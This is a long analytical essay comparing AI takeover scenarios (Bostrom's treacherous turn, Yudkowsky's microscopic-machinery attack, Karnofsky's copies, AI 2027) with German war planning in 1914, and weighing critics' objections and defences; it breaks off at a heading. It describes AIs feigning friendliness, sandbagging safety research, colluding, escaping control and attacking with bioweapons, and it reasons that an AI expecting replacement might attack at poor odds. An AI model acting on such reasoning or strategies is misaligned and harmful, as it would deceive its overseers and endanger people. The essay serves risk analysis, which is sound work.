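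Bad odds today can be worth taking if they are about to get worse, but only if the fight is likely to come anyway. Suppose a German general considers peace as good as victory, and gives an attack in 1914 a 40 percent chance of success and a war in 1917 a 10 percent chance. If he is certain that war will come, he should attack now, even though he expects to lose. If he sees only a 50 percent chance of a later war, he should wait, because Germany would then have a 50 percent chance of avoiding war and a 5 percent chance of fighting one and winning, or 55 percent in total. With these odds, attacking makes sense only if the chance of a later war is above two-thirds.

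Many German leaders thought war was very likely to come eventually. In December 1912 Moltke called it unavoidable and said "the sooner the better", and Lieber finds that the civilian government shared his view. But Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the foreign secretary in 1910, had said privately that nobody would start a war unless Germany did, because neither the French government nor the British wanted one. Van Evera adds that Germany's army increases after 1912 provoked the larger Russian and French increases that alarmed it. If Kiderlen was right, the gamble also rested on a false belief, but about politics rather than about weapons.

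Van Evera had also raised an objection that applies to the whole idea of a knowing gamble. A larger Russian army threatened Germany's existence only if Russia could use its numbers to conquer. If defence was as strong as the pessimists in the General Staff thought, Germany could have dug in and waited, as the elder Moltke had proposed. The younger Moltke therefore seems to have thought defence strong when he considered attacking France but weak when he imagined a Russian attack. His two fears are compatible if he was thinking of attrition, in which the side with more men and money may eventually win however well the other defends. Stein reports that he did expect a long war to be decided by the ability to mobilise all resources. But attrition is slow and gives the weaker side time to negotiate, so on this reading the danger after 1917 was less urgent than the generals said.

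Germany as a whole also prepared badly for the war that Moltke expected. Stein finds glaring flaws in its economic planning and no coordination between army and navy. The War Ministry's obstruction explains the missing stockpiles, but not why the General Staff, which wrote its own campaign plans, had no plan ready for the war of attrition its officers feared. Perhaps they thought a long war could not be won and saw no point in planning for one. Stein describes a growing fatalism among them.

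The quotations also need to be read with caution. Talk of Russian strength helped the General Staff get more soldiers, and Van Evera accepts that military spokesmen exaggerated the threat for such reasons. One of the most explicit statements, in which Moltke urged the foreign secretary, Jagow, in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, comes from Jagow's recollection after Germany had lost. However, the same argument appears in private letters and telegrams from 1914, so hindsight cannot account for all of it.

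Lieber offers his account as a replacement for the "cult of the offensive" explanation. Snyder disputed Lieber's account in an exchange published as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). The evidence better fits a mixture of mistake and knowing gamble. Moltke doubted that the war would be short, while the War Ministry and many of Schlieffen's pupils did not, and nearly all of them agreed to attack.

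### Whether there was a Schlieffen Plan

Terence Zuber, a retired American officer, argued in 1999 that the Schlieffen Plan was never a war plan. In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, he says that Schlieffen's memorandum deals with a war against France alone and uses 96 divisions, when Germany had 72 in 1906. He concludes that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a larger army. In Schlieffen's last great war game, late in 1905, the Germans stood on the defensive on both fronts and used railways to counterattack. After the war, according to Zuber, retired staff officers protected the General Staff's reputation by presenting the memorandum as a nearly infallible recipe for victory that Moltke had spoiled.

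Most historians have not accepted this. Gerhard Gross replied in 2008, using newly found sources, that there was a Schlieffen plan, and Terence Holmes argued in 2009 that the army described in the memorandum can be verified. Holmes agrees that Schlieffen wanted an all-out attack only in a war against France alone. *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, in The Strategy Bridge, reports his view that Moltke misread the memorandum in 1911 as a plan for a two-front war. Stein notes that recent researchers call the 1914 plan the Moltke plan because Moltke had changed so much of it.

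Even if Zuber is right, Germany still attacked through Belgium in 1914 with too few men. The dispute does bear on whether the planners knew they were gambling, because both Zuber and Holmes portray Schlieffen as more cautious than his legend suggests. It also gives a reason to distrust the officers' memoirs. The officers insisted that the plan was perfect and blamed its failure on the timidity of the younger Moltke, who was dead by then, so they were unlikely to record any doubts of their own about it.

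### What better reasoning would have changed

A better reasoner would have found the flaw in Foch's arithmetic in a few minutes. He would also have asked why Britain should let Germany defeat France and then face a stronger Germany alone. To the extent that false beliefs caused the disaster, greater intelligence would have prevented it, and a far more capable planner should not repeat it.

Intelligence would have helped less against the bias that Snyder describes. The General Staff included some of the ablest officers in Europe, and they had learned the truth about French railways from their own war games. They set it aside because it counted against the kind of war they wanted to plan. A cleverer staff with the same interests might only have written a more persuasive case for attacking. Germany needed someone outside the staff with the knowledge and authority to reject the plan, and it had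 no such person.

The pressure to act before a window closes is even harder to remove by better reasoning. A perfect reasoner in Moltke's place would have checked whether war was really unavoidable and whether Germany could have held out on the defensive, and might well have decided to wait. But if Moltke's fears on both points were right, better reasoning would have confirmed the decision to attack at poor odds. The same would be true of an AI that expected its developers to replace it. So showing that an attack would probably fail does not show that an intelligent attacker would decide against it.

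## Scenarios in which an AI wins by one sudden blow

The scenarios that made AI takeover famous describe an AI that attacks only when it is almost sure to win, though an AI that expected its developers to replace it might attack at poor odds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best known of these scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises its four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes better at this work than they are, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes its developers' control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing everyone at the start so that nobody can interfere.

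Bostrom calls an AI's change from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines years in which smarter machines have fewer accidents, until people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. That would be true of weak AIs. A more capable one might pass every test because it was not yet powerful enough to gain anything by failing. Bostrom adds that it might even malfunction in some reassuring way and let its developers shut it down, if it expected them to give its successor similar goals.

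Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a faster scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI with internet access gets someone to do a small physical job without that person knowing what it is for. The AI uses the result to build microscopic machinery that copies itself, spreads it around the world unnoticed, and kills everyone on Earth "within the same second".

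Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise calls predicting the details a fairly hopeless task, partly because an AI would prefer methods nobody had foreseen. But the scenario is a lower bound only if its plan would work.

### An opponent who does not know

Of the three charges drawn from 1914, reliance on a decisive first move fits these scenarios best. If Yudkowsky's attack killed most people but left a few governments working, the survivors would know what had attacked them and could bomb its data centres or cut their power. After its defeat at the Marne, the German army was able to dig in on French soil and fight for four more years. An AI whose first attack failed would have much less to fall back on, unless it had already built power stations and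 factories that it could run without people.

Yudkowsky stresses that people must make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. The AI in his scenario has nearly the same problem, since a failed attack would warn its victims. He comes close to saying so about a different task, destroying all the world's AI chips. He writes that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at that "because people will notice".

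The charge of assuming a passive opponent fits these scenarios less well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect people to resist if they know they are under attack, which is why the AI in their scenarios hides. In 1914 Germany declared war and marched in the open, which gave Joffre about two weeks to move his troops before the Marne. Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume no warning, so a critic who lists countermeasures must also show that somebody would notice the attack in time to use them.

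Somebody might well notice the AI's preparations, because it has to keep them secret until they are complete. If it ran a 1 percent risk of discovery each week, its chance of staying hidden for two years would be only about 35 percent. A much more capable AI could run smaller risks or finish sooner. But developers who have read these scenarios are already looking for signs of such a plan, and the break-outs of 2026 gave them more reason to look.

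Precise timing matters least in these scenarios. If a step in Bostrom's scenario comes late, the AI can keep acting friendly for longer. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI with no fixed lifespan could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence. Moltke could not wait once Russia had begun to mobilise. But Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it, so an AI that waited too long might face equally capable rivals.

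### The people an AI would have to rely on

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that takeover stories leave out most of the friction. He discusses two. In the first, which he adapts from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, an AI without a body takes over by persuading, bribing and blackmailing people, and holds off the world's governments by threatening to have rogue officers use nuclear weapons. In the second, from the online forum LessWrong, a language model built to make money escapes, works with China and Iran to destabilise Western governments, and then manipulates China's leaders too.

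Elkus points out that only the humans in these stories meet friction. Governments struggle to adapt, while the AI's bribes work and its helpers do as it wants. Yet the AI has no body, so it depends on people for everything it does outside a computer. Those people have their own goals. They lie, misunderstand, and sometimes act against their own interests as well as the AI's. Elkus thinks that being clever doesn't make anyone much better at getting what they want from others, and that overconfidence can make clever people worse at it.

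Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. He relied on his secret services to find out how Ukrainians would respond, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest that would weaken the government. But informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and the officers told Putin what he wanted to hear. Nobody had the power to contradict him. Elkus also blames poor military planning and bad luck. As a dictator, Putin could punish people who misled him, which an AI in hiding would find harder.

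People also deceive machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to make the companies' software raise fares, and a good deal of internet traffic consists of fake users producing fake clicks. An AI that studied human behavior through such data would learn many false things. Elkus adds that people would have their own AI tools for deceiving it. He also recalls that American public health authorities, despite vast resources, failed to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, a task that should be far easier than taking over the world.

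Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios. He calls them bad science fiction because in them human selfishness and folly always help the machine and never hinder it.

His argument is strongest against plans that need many people to cooperate for a long time, like the two he chose. Masks needed the cooperation of hundreds of millions of people, while Yudkowsky's AI needs one person to do a small job. Bostrom also thought a single accomplice would probably be enough. The Ukraine example still counts against a planner who works in secret, however few helpers it has, because Putin's secrecy shut out the advisers who might have corrected him. An AI that hid its plans from humanity also could not test a weapon openly or ask human experts to check its plans.

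Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies a newer version of the friction argument to whole societies. It argues that markets and societies would react to an AI's actions in ways that no amount of intelligence could reliably predict. A commenter at Understanding AI answers arguments of this kind by saying that fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. Nobody can predict for long what the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor will do, but fast control systems can keep it in place by correcting it continually. This answer works well for an AI that acts gradually and watches the results, but it does little for one that relies on a single blow, because by the time that AI learned of a mistake it would have lost the advantage of surprise.

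### Where the new technology would come from

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argued that both Bostrom's AI and Yudkowsky's may need to invent something that no human laboratory can make, and doubted that thinking harder would speed this up very much. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in science. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The critic replied that developing the program took far longer than a day, and that scientists can't learn about the world by playing against themselves.

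New machines also need special materials, factories and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. The critic argued that even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments to get data it lacked, and would want to be sure that a weapon worked before relying on it. Napoleon won followers partly by his presence and his record, and an AI that communicated by text or video might not inspire the same loyalty in its human helpers. It would depend on any front man it used, and governments could freeze its accounts if it relied on money. The critic accepted that each of these problems might be solvable.

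Critics used to raise similar doubts about protein folding, asking Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He notes that he hears this less often since the AI program AlphaFold 2 came out. The example shows how badly people can misjudge what is hard for a machine. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also supports the critic's point about data.

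Another forum member replied to the critic that a cleverer researcher needs fewer experiments, and that only one of many possible technologies has to come quickly. The member expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years. It would be much harder for an AI to hide its work for five years than for a day.

### Winning by numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity even if it had no brilliant plan and was not much smarter than people. Karnofsky imagined an AI, developed in about 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimated that the computing power used to train this one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many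 copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or engineer. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

In Karnofsky's main version, people give AI most of its power because doing so is profitable. They put it in charge of business decisions, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly behave themselves until they can act together. Karnofsky admits that people could shut down most of the AIs by attacking a few large data centres, so the AIs first need somewhere safe. They recruit or deceive humans into providing property and servers, and build up enough weapons there to deter an attack. He compares the final outbreak to a revolution, in which people who had kept quiet quickly start fighting once they see that they could win together.

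This scenario can absorb setbacks better than a single blow can. If people catch one group of AIs, the others can carry on, and the AIs can do for one another many of the jobs for which Elkus's mastermind needs unreliable humans. (Copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, though, so a hundred million of them are not a hundred million second opinions.)

The charge of assuming a passive opponent, however, is more serious here. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, and his scenario requires people to keep installing AI despite them. This is plausible, since a company that stopped would lose money to its competitors. He also assumes that AIs would coordinate against humans, but leaves the reasons for another time. The AIs could lose their advantage in numbers if those from different developers distrusted one another, or if some reported the others.

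Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants appearing in about 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, quotes him as saying that this might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei's imagined population is smaller than Karnofsky's but much cleverer, and it arrives nine years earlier.

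### The stronger player

Yudkowsky has a more general reply to critics who find fault with a particular plan. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he can't predict exactly how a person would lose to Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well. But he can still "predict who wins the game". Likewise, people's failure to guess a stronger player's winning move is not evidence that the player lacks one.

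That goes slightly too far. If many able people searched for a way to take over the world and found only bad ones, this would be some evidence that good ones are rare, but the evidence would be weaker the further an AI surpassed them. The argument also assumes that intelligence brings power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that large increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no great power, and suggests that an AI might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

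Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas humanity starts with the armies, the power stations and the data centres. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much difference a head start makes. Titotal is an amateur, with about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game, according to the usual rating formula. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, it won about half the games. When it started without a rook, it won almost every game, and titotal needed about fifty games to beat it once.

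Titotal's experiment refutes the claim that the cleverer side always wins, but later results have made it less reassuring. Stockfish looks for the best move against a strong opponent, which is a poor way to trick an amateur from a losing position. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how one of these versions played strong club players and masters on 29 November 2025. It began 31 of the games without a rook and won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it moved quickly and its opponents had at least 90 minutes each. Everyone who beat it played almost perfectly. In fast games where Leela starts without its queen, a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even, so Titotal would probably lose most of them.

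People also did much worse with less time. At rook odds against Leela, top grandmasters performed about 600 rating points worse in games of a few minutes than the Jerusalem results would suggest for long games. Joffre's two weeks mattered for the same reason, and a surprise attack would leave defenders without such time.

Humans can still win if the handicap is large enough. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* reported in March 2026 that strong grandmasters could beat the program in fast games when it gave up its queen for a knight, though average grandmasters could not. Results from ordinary online games may overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on out of curiosity.

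We can't tell from these games how many pieces humanity's head start is worth. Titotal thinks secrets, betrayal and new technology would help the cleverer side in a real conflict. But Leela's trainers could let it practise as often as they liked against programs that imitate human players. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, but not humanity's response to the whole attack.

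Yudkowsky made a version of the stronger-player argument that events could test within days. In March 2016, during AlphaGo's match against a top Go professional, he wrote that superhuman play might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky (2016) added a note admitting that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post.

A takeover forecast is much harder to prove wrong, because only a real attempt could settle whether a superintelligence would find a better plan than the ones critics have faulted. The forecast becomes testable only if the forecaster says how large a handicap would defeat the AI. Someone might predict, for example, that an AI could not escape from a single data centre where people monitored it and controlled its power supply. Researchers could then test successive models in safe conditions to see whether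 they overcome increasingly large handicaps. Failures by today's models would not show that a superintelligence would fail, but a steady trend across models would be better evidence than an analogy with chess.

Since 2025, the chess results have weakened the argument that a large material advantage makes people safe. Amodei's essay has also brought the argument from numbers to a much wider public. The break-outs of 2026 have made it harder to assume that everyone will be unaware of the danger, though people who expect trouble may still miss a particular plot. Secrecy also matters less in some newer scenarios. In *AI 2027* (2025), governments come to trust the AI and give it much of the power that Bostrom's AI had to gather in secret.

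## AI 2027 and takeover by an AI that governments already trust

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes an AI that works in the open for more than two years, advising officials and running factories, before it kills anyone. The AIs that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, by contrast, have to hide until they attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

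AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to act in humanity's interest. In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, almost everyone dies in 2030.

### Control first, violence later

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs take over the company's programming in early 2027 and speed up the research that produces their successors. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February, which keeps the Chinese company DeepCent close behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks but, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers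 from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, with no concern for what people want.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers notice that their AI model Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Neither finding proves that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. With DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, two months behind, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

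Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress have access to Agent-5, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup by then, but people could probably still shut it down, so it goes on giving good advice and mostly follows the rules. Although nobody has died, AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

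In AI 2027, the military build-up comes in 2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is developing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans the work and ordinary regulations do not apply. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the AIs propose a way to end the arms race. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish, but the two AIs have agreed to build it around their own goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, but it waits because waiting improves its chances of success. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones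 after the survivors.

In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, co-author Eli Lifland says the AIs in the story are "not in a rush". They first make sure they could survive without people. He considers the outcome settled once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, and the biological attack is only one way it could end.

The criticism that takeover forecasts rely on a decisive first move mostly doesn't apply to AI 2027, because the attack comes two and a half years after the AI has won. The takeover looks more like a coup than an invasion. Even if its weapons worked badly, Consensus-1 would still have the drones, the factories and the trust of most governments.

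The physical build-up looks too fast, though. AI 2027 estimates that the robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year by itself, and sooner with help from the human economy. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every six months, the factories would have built about 60 million more by mid-2030, or fewer than one for every hundred people. Yet in the scenario, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, so AI 2027 must assume much faster growth later. A slower build-up would delay the ending but not necessarily change it, as long as people kept trusting the AI.

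### Reacting to the wrong opponent

The people in AI 2027 spy, leak, hold hearings, sabotage foreign data centres and draw up plans to bomb them. OpenBrain and the government even agree on an emergency shutdown system. But nearly all of this effort is aimed at the rival country. When American intelligence agencies consider a rogue AI, they mainly worry that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. The takeover depends on people continuing to misjudge which opponent is the dangerous one, and fear of China gives them a reason to.

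The takeover in AI 2027 also requires only a few people to make this misjudgement. Six committee members vote to continue despite seeing evidence of sabotage, and if one of them had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. AI 2027 clearly treats the decision as open, since its hopeful ending branches off from the same vote. But that ending isn't safe either. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write one in which people had more than two or three months to fix the AI, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

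A critic should therefore concentrate on autumn 2027, when Agent-4 must look trustworthy for about three months to a handful of people who have been warned about it. This requirement is much weaker than the secrecy that Yudkowsky's AI needs, because Agent-4 can be under suspicion as long as it keeps the evidence inconclusive while its owners fear a competitor.

*AI 2027* draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out a crisis and faced such decisions. Its authors write that the exercises forced them to be more concrete and gave them a better sense of the strategic choices. But *AI 2027* does not tally how the exercises ended, how often players shut the AI down, or what happened when they tried.

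Such a tally would be good evidence on the charge that the forecast assumes a passive opponent, because a player acting as president can do things that the author of a story did not expect. The evidence would be limited, since a human playing a superintelligence can only make human moves, and people who come to play a game about AI takeover are already suspicious of the AI. Still, a record of what happened in the games is better evidence than the fact that they were played, because Schlieffen's staff also played war games and set aside the ones in which the French moved their troops by rail.

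### Filters, lamps and a reproduction number of 18

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) concentrates on the final attack and leaves the dates and the danger of misaligned AI to others. In his view, *AI 2027* gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet in the same scenario, people can expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation with medicine that good should also be much harder to kill with germs.

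His defences are mostly things people already know how to make. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air. Sensors would alert people within hours of infection and detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. New treatments would strengthen the immune system. As a rough illustration, he suggests that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warning by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. If these effects are independent, together they would cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5).

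A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, run as high as 18. Buterin's measures would bring that down to 1, where each infected person infects one other on average and the outbreak stops growing.

This calculation assumes that the measures are in place everywhere people infect one another. If they cover only half of transmission, the unprotected half still produces nine new infections per case and the protected half adds 0.5, so the reproduction number falls only to 9.5. If they cover 90 percent, it falls to 2.7. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infections would include about 20,000 people at 2.7. At 9.5 the calculation gives six billion, so in practice the disease would run out of people to infect. For a milder disease with a reproduction number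 of 3, covering about 71 percent of transmission would be enough to stop the growth.

So the argument depends more on how many buildings have the equipment by 2030 than on whether anyone can invent it. Buterin concedes that some of his measures look unrealistic at today's pace, when much government work is still done with pen and paper. But he thinks a critic may use the scenario's own assumptions. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit lamps and sensors in our buildings.

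The form of the attack makes his task harder. The weapons in the scenario spread quietly until the AI triggers them, so people would need the sensors to know they were infected. If the sensors failed, even complete coverage would cut transmission only by a factor of 6 (4 × 1.5), and a disease with a reproduction number of 18 would still infect three people per case. The AI also releases a dozen of these weapons in major cities at once, so slowing each one gains less time than it would in a natural outbreak.

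Buterin thinks a high probability that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, even if people weren't assured of a clean victory. This argument suits Consensus-1, which refuses to act until it is nearly certain of success. If deterred, though, Consensus-1 would still be in power and could use the extra time to get rid of the defences.

Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities, or AIs that do not answer to Consensus-1, must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. In the race ending, all three conditions have probably failed by 2029. His argument is therefore that people could still choose a different path before then, by keeping several AIs of similar strength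 controlled by different groups.

### The builder of the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments and accepted much of it. He agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if a rival company had a trustworthy AI, but in the race ending nobody has one. Nearly all the new technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from AIs that belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent, so the attacker would design the filters and sensors. It could leave out any defenses that might stop it, or build them badly.

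To counter persuasion, Buterin wants officials to have their own AI advisers, only slightly less capable than the AI trying to influence them, and notes that many officials already consult more than one AI. Kokotajlo raised the same difficulty here, asking who would supply such an adviser. DeepCent's AI might be capable enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust it anyway.

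Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how fast AI might advance, doubted that the sabotage would go unnoticed. OpenBrain's staff do not want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for the same. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

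Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list ten good ways to stop OpenAI's leaders from gaining too much power, and quite possibly the company would be doing none of them. People would disagree about whether that was sinister or just a different set of priorities. An AI could similarly fund many showy defence projects and neglect the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, answered that OpenAI would give way if the government and most of civil society pressed it, and that a company's whole staff would have at least that much influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded that this differed from the situation he had been imagining, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees did not.

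The disagreement therefore depends on whether the AI's owners trust it. Suspicious owners could check its work, but in this scenario they stopped being suspicious in 2027. Even then, some defences would be much harder to sabotage than others. People already know about air filters, so they would notice if an AI left them off its list, and anyone with a particle counter made before 2027 could test whether a filter worked. A sensor for unknown viruses would be easier to sabotage, because few people could say what it ought to detect and an AI could build in a blind spot. Buterin's factor of 4 for cleaner air is therefore more reliable than his factor of 3 for early warning.

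Lifland added that the AI would also have to stop people from discovering a reliable way to check an AI's goals, even though it had used such a method to build its successor. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that the requirement might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans.

Davidson also disputed Kokotajlo's view that an honest AI would lose if it was six months behind a misaligned one. He thought six months would matter little, because both the takeover and the defences need physical equipment that takes years to install. The scenario's dates support him somewhat, since superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A defender who started six months late would still have about two years. Joffre had a similar advantage in 1914, when the Germans' long march gave him time to move troops by train. But the argument works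 only if the defender controls its own factories, and Kokotajlo expects OpenBrain to have bought, absorbed or ruined its competitors by then.

He also said he would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Events have moved somewhat in that direction. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to the scenario by the same organisation, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind.

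More competitors would help only if at least one of their AIs was on humanity's side. Kokotajlo thinks this unlikely, because making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. Finnveden expects several misaligned AIs to join forces against people and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them would not report the others for a reward. He points out that humans have courts and a habit of keeping contracts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have trouble trusting one another. Finnveden thinks people would probably fail to make a good enough offer. The peaceful merger of Agent-5 with its Chinese rival depends on whether misaligned AIs would cooperate, which Buterin's essay hardly discusses.

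Kokotajlo's most significant concession was about the attack itself. He suspects that whatever happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the story, perhaps a messy war. He and his colleagues were trying to keep the text short and simple. Lifland later told AXRP that they probably should have included more strange events. He gave the example of an event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance that it never happens during the scenario's five years is only about 16 percent.

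This is friction, and AI 2027 acknowledges leaving much of it out. The omission does not clearly favour either side. An accident in October 2027 might expose Agent-4, while an accident in 2030 would probably come too late to matter. Kokotajlo still considers the situation grim once a deceptive superintelligence has the trust of its maker and the US government, because by then it is more capable than its opponents and in a stronger position.

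### Alert defenders in 2026

Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, doubted that people ever build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such psychosis appeared. Two episodes in software security in 2026 are more encouraging.

Buterin had argued that good AI should eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because programmers could use it to find every serious flaw before they released their code. He worried about a period in which only attackers had such a tool. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders the tool first. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier ones, so it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's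 ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the model may have helped them less than it would have helped attackers.

Defenders had a head start of only about two months. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

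The second episode concerned PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers audited it with the help of OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that the language's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

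This gives Buterin's argument some support. Defenders used AI to find the flaws first, wrote the fixes quickly, and accepted real inconvenience while they installed them. Anyone who writes a scenario in which institutions merely watch an attack unfold should explain why institutions behaved so differently in October 2026. Deployment was still the slow part, as it would be with air filters, because a fix protects only the servers that have it installed.

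But these defenders knew that they had enemies, and they did not have to trust the AI that helped them, because an engineer can reproduce a flaw that a model reports and check that the fix works. In the scenario, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. It could report a hundred genuine flaws and withhold the one it planned to use, and people would trust it more each time they confirmed one of the hundred. The episodes of 2026 show how quickly people act once they know of a danger, but they are weak evidence of how people would act if their adviser assured them that there was no danger.

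Using models from two companies is a partial remedy, since one model might find what the other concealed. This would fail if the models colluded or had learned the same blind spots from similar training data.

### The date in the title

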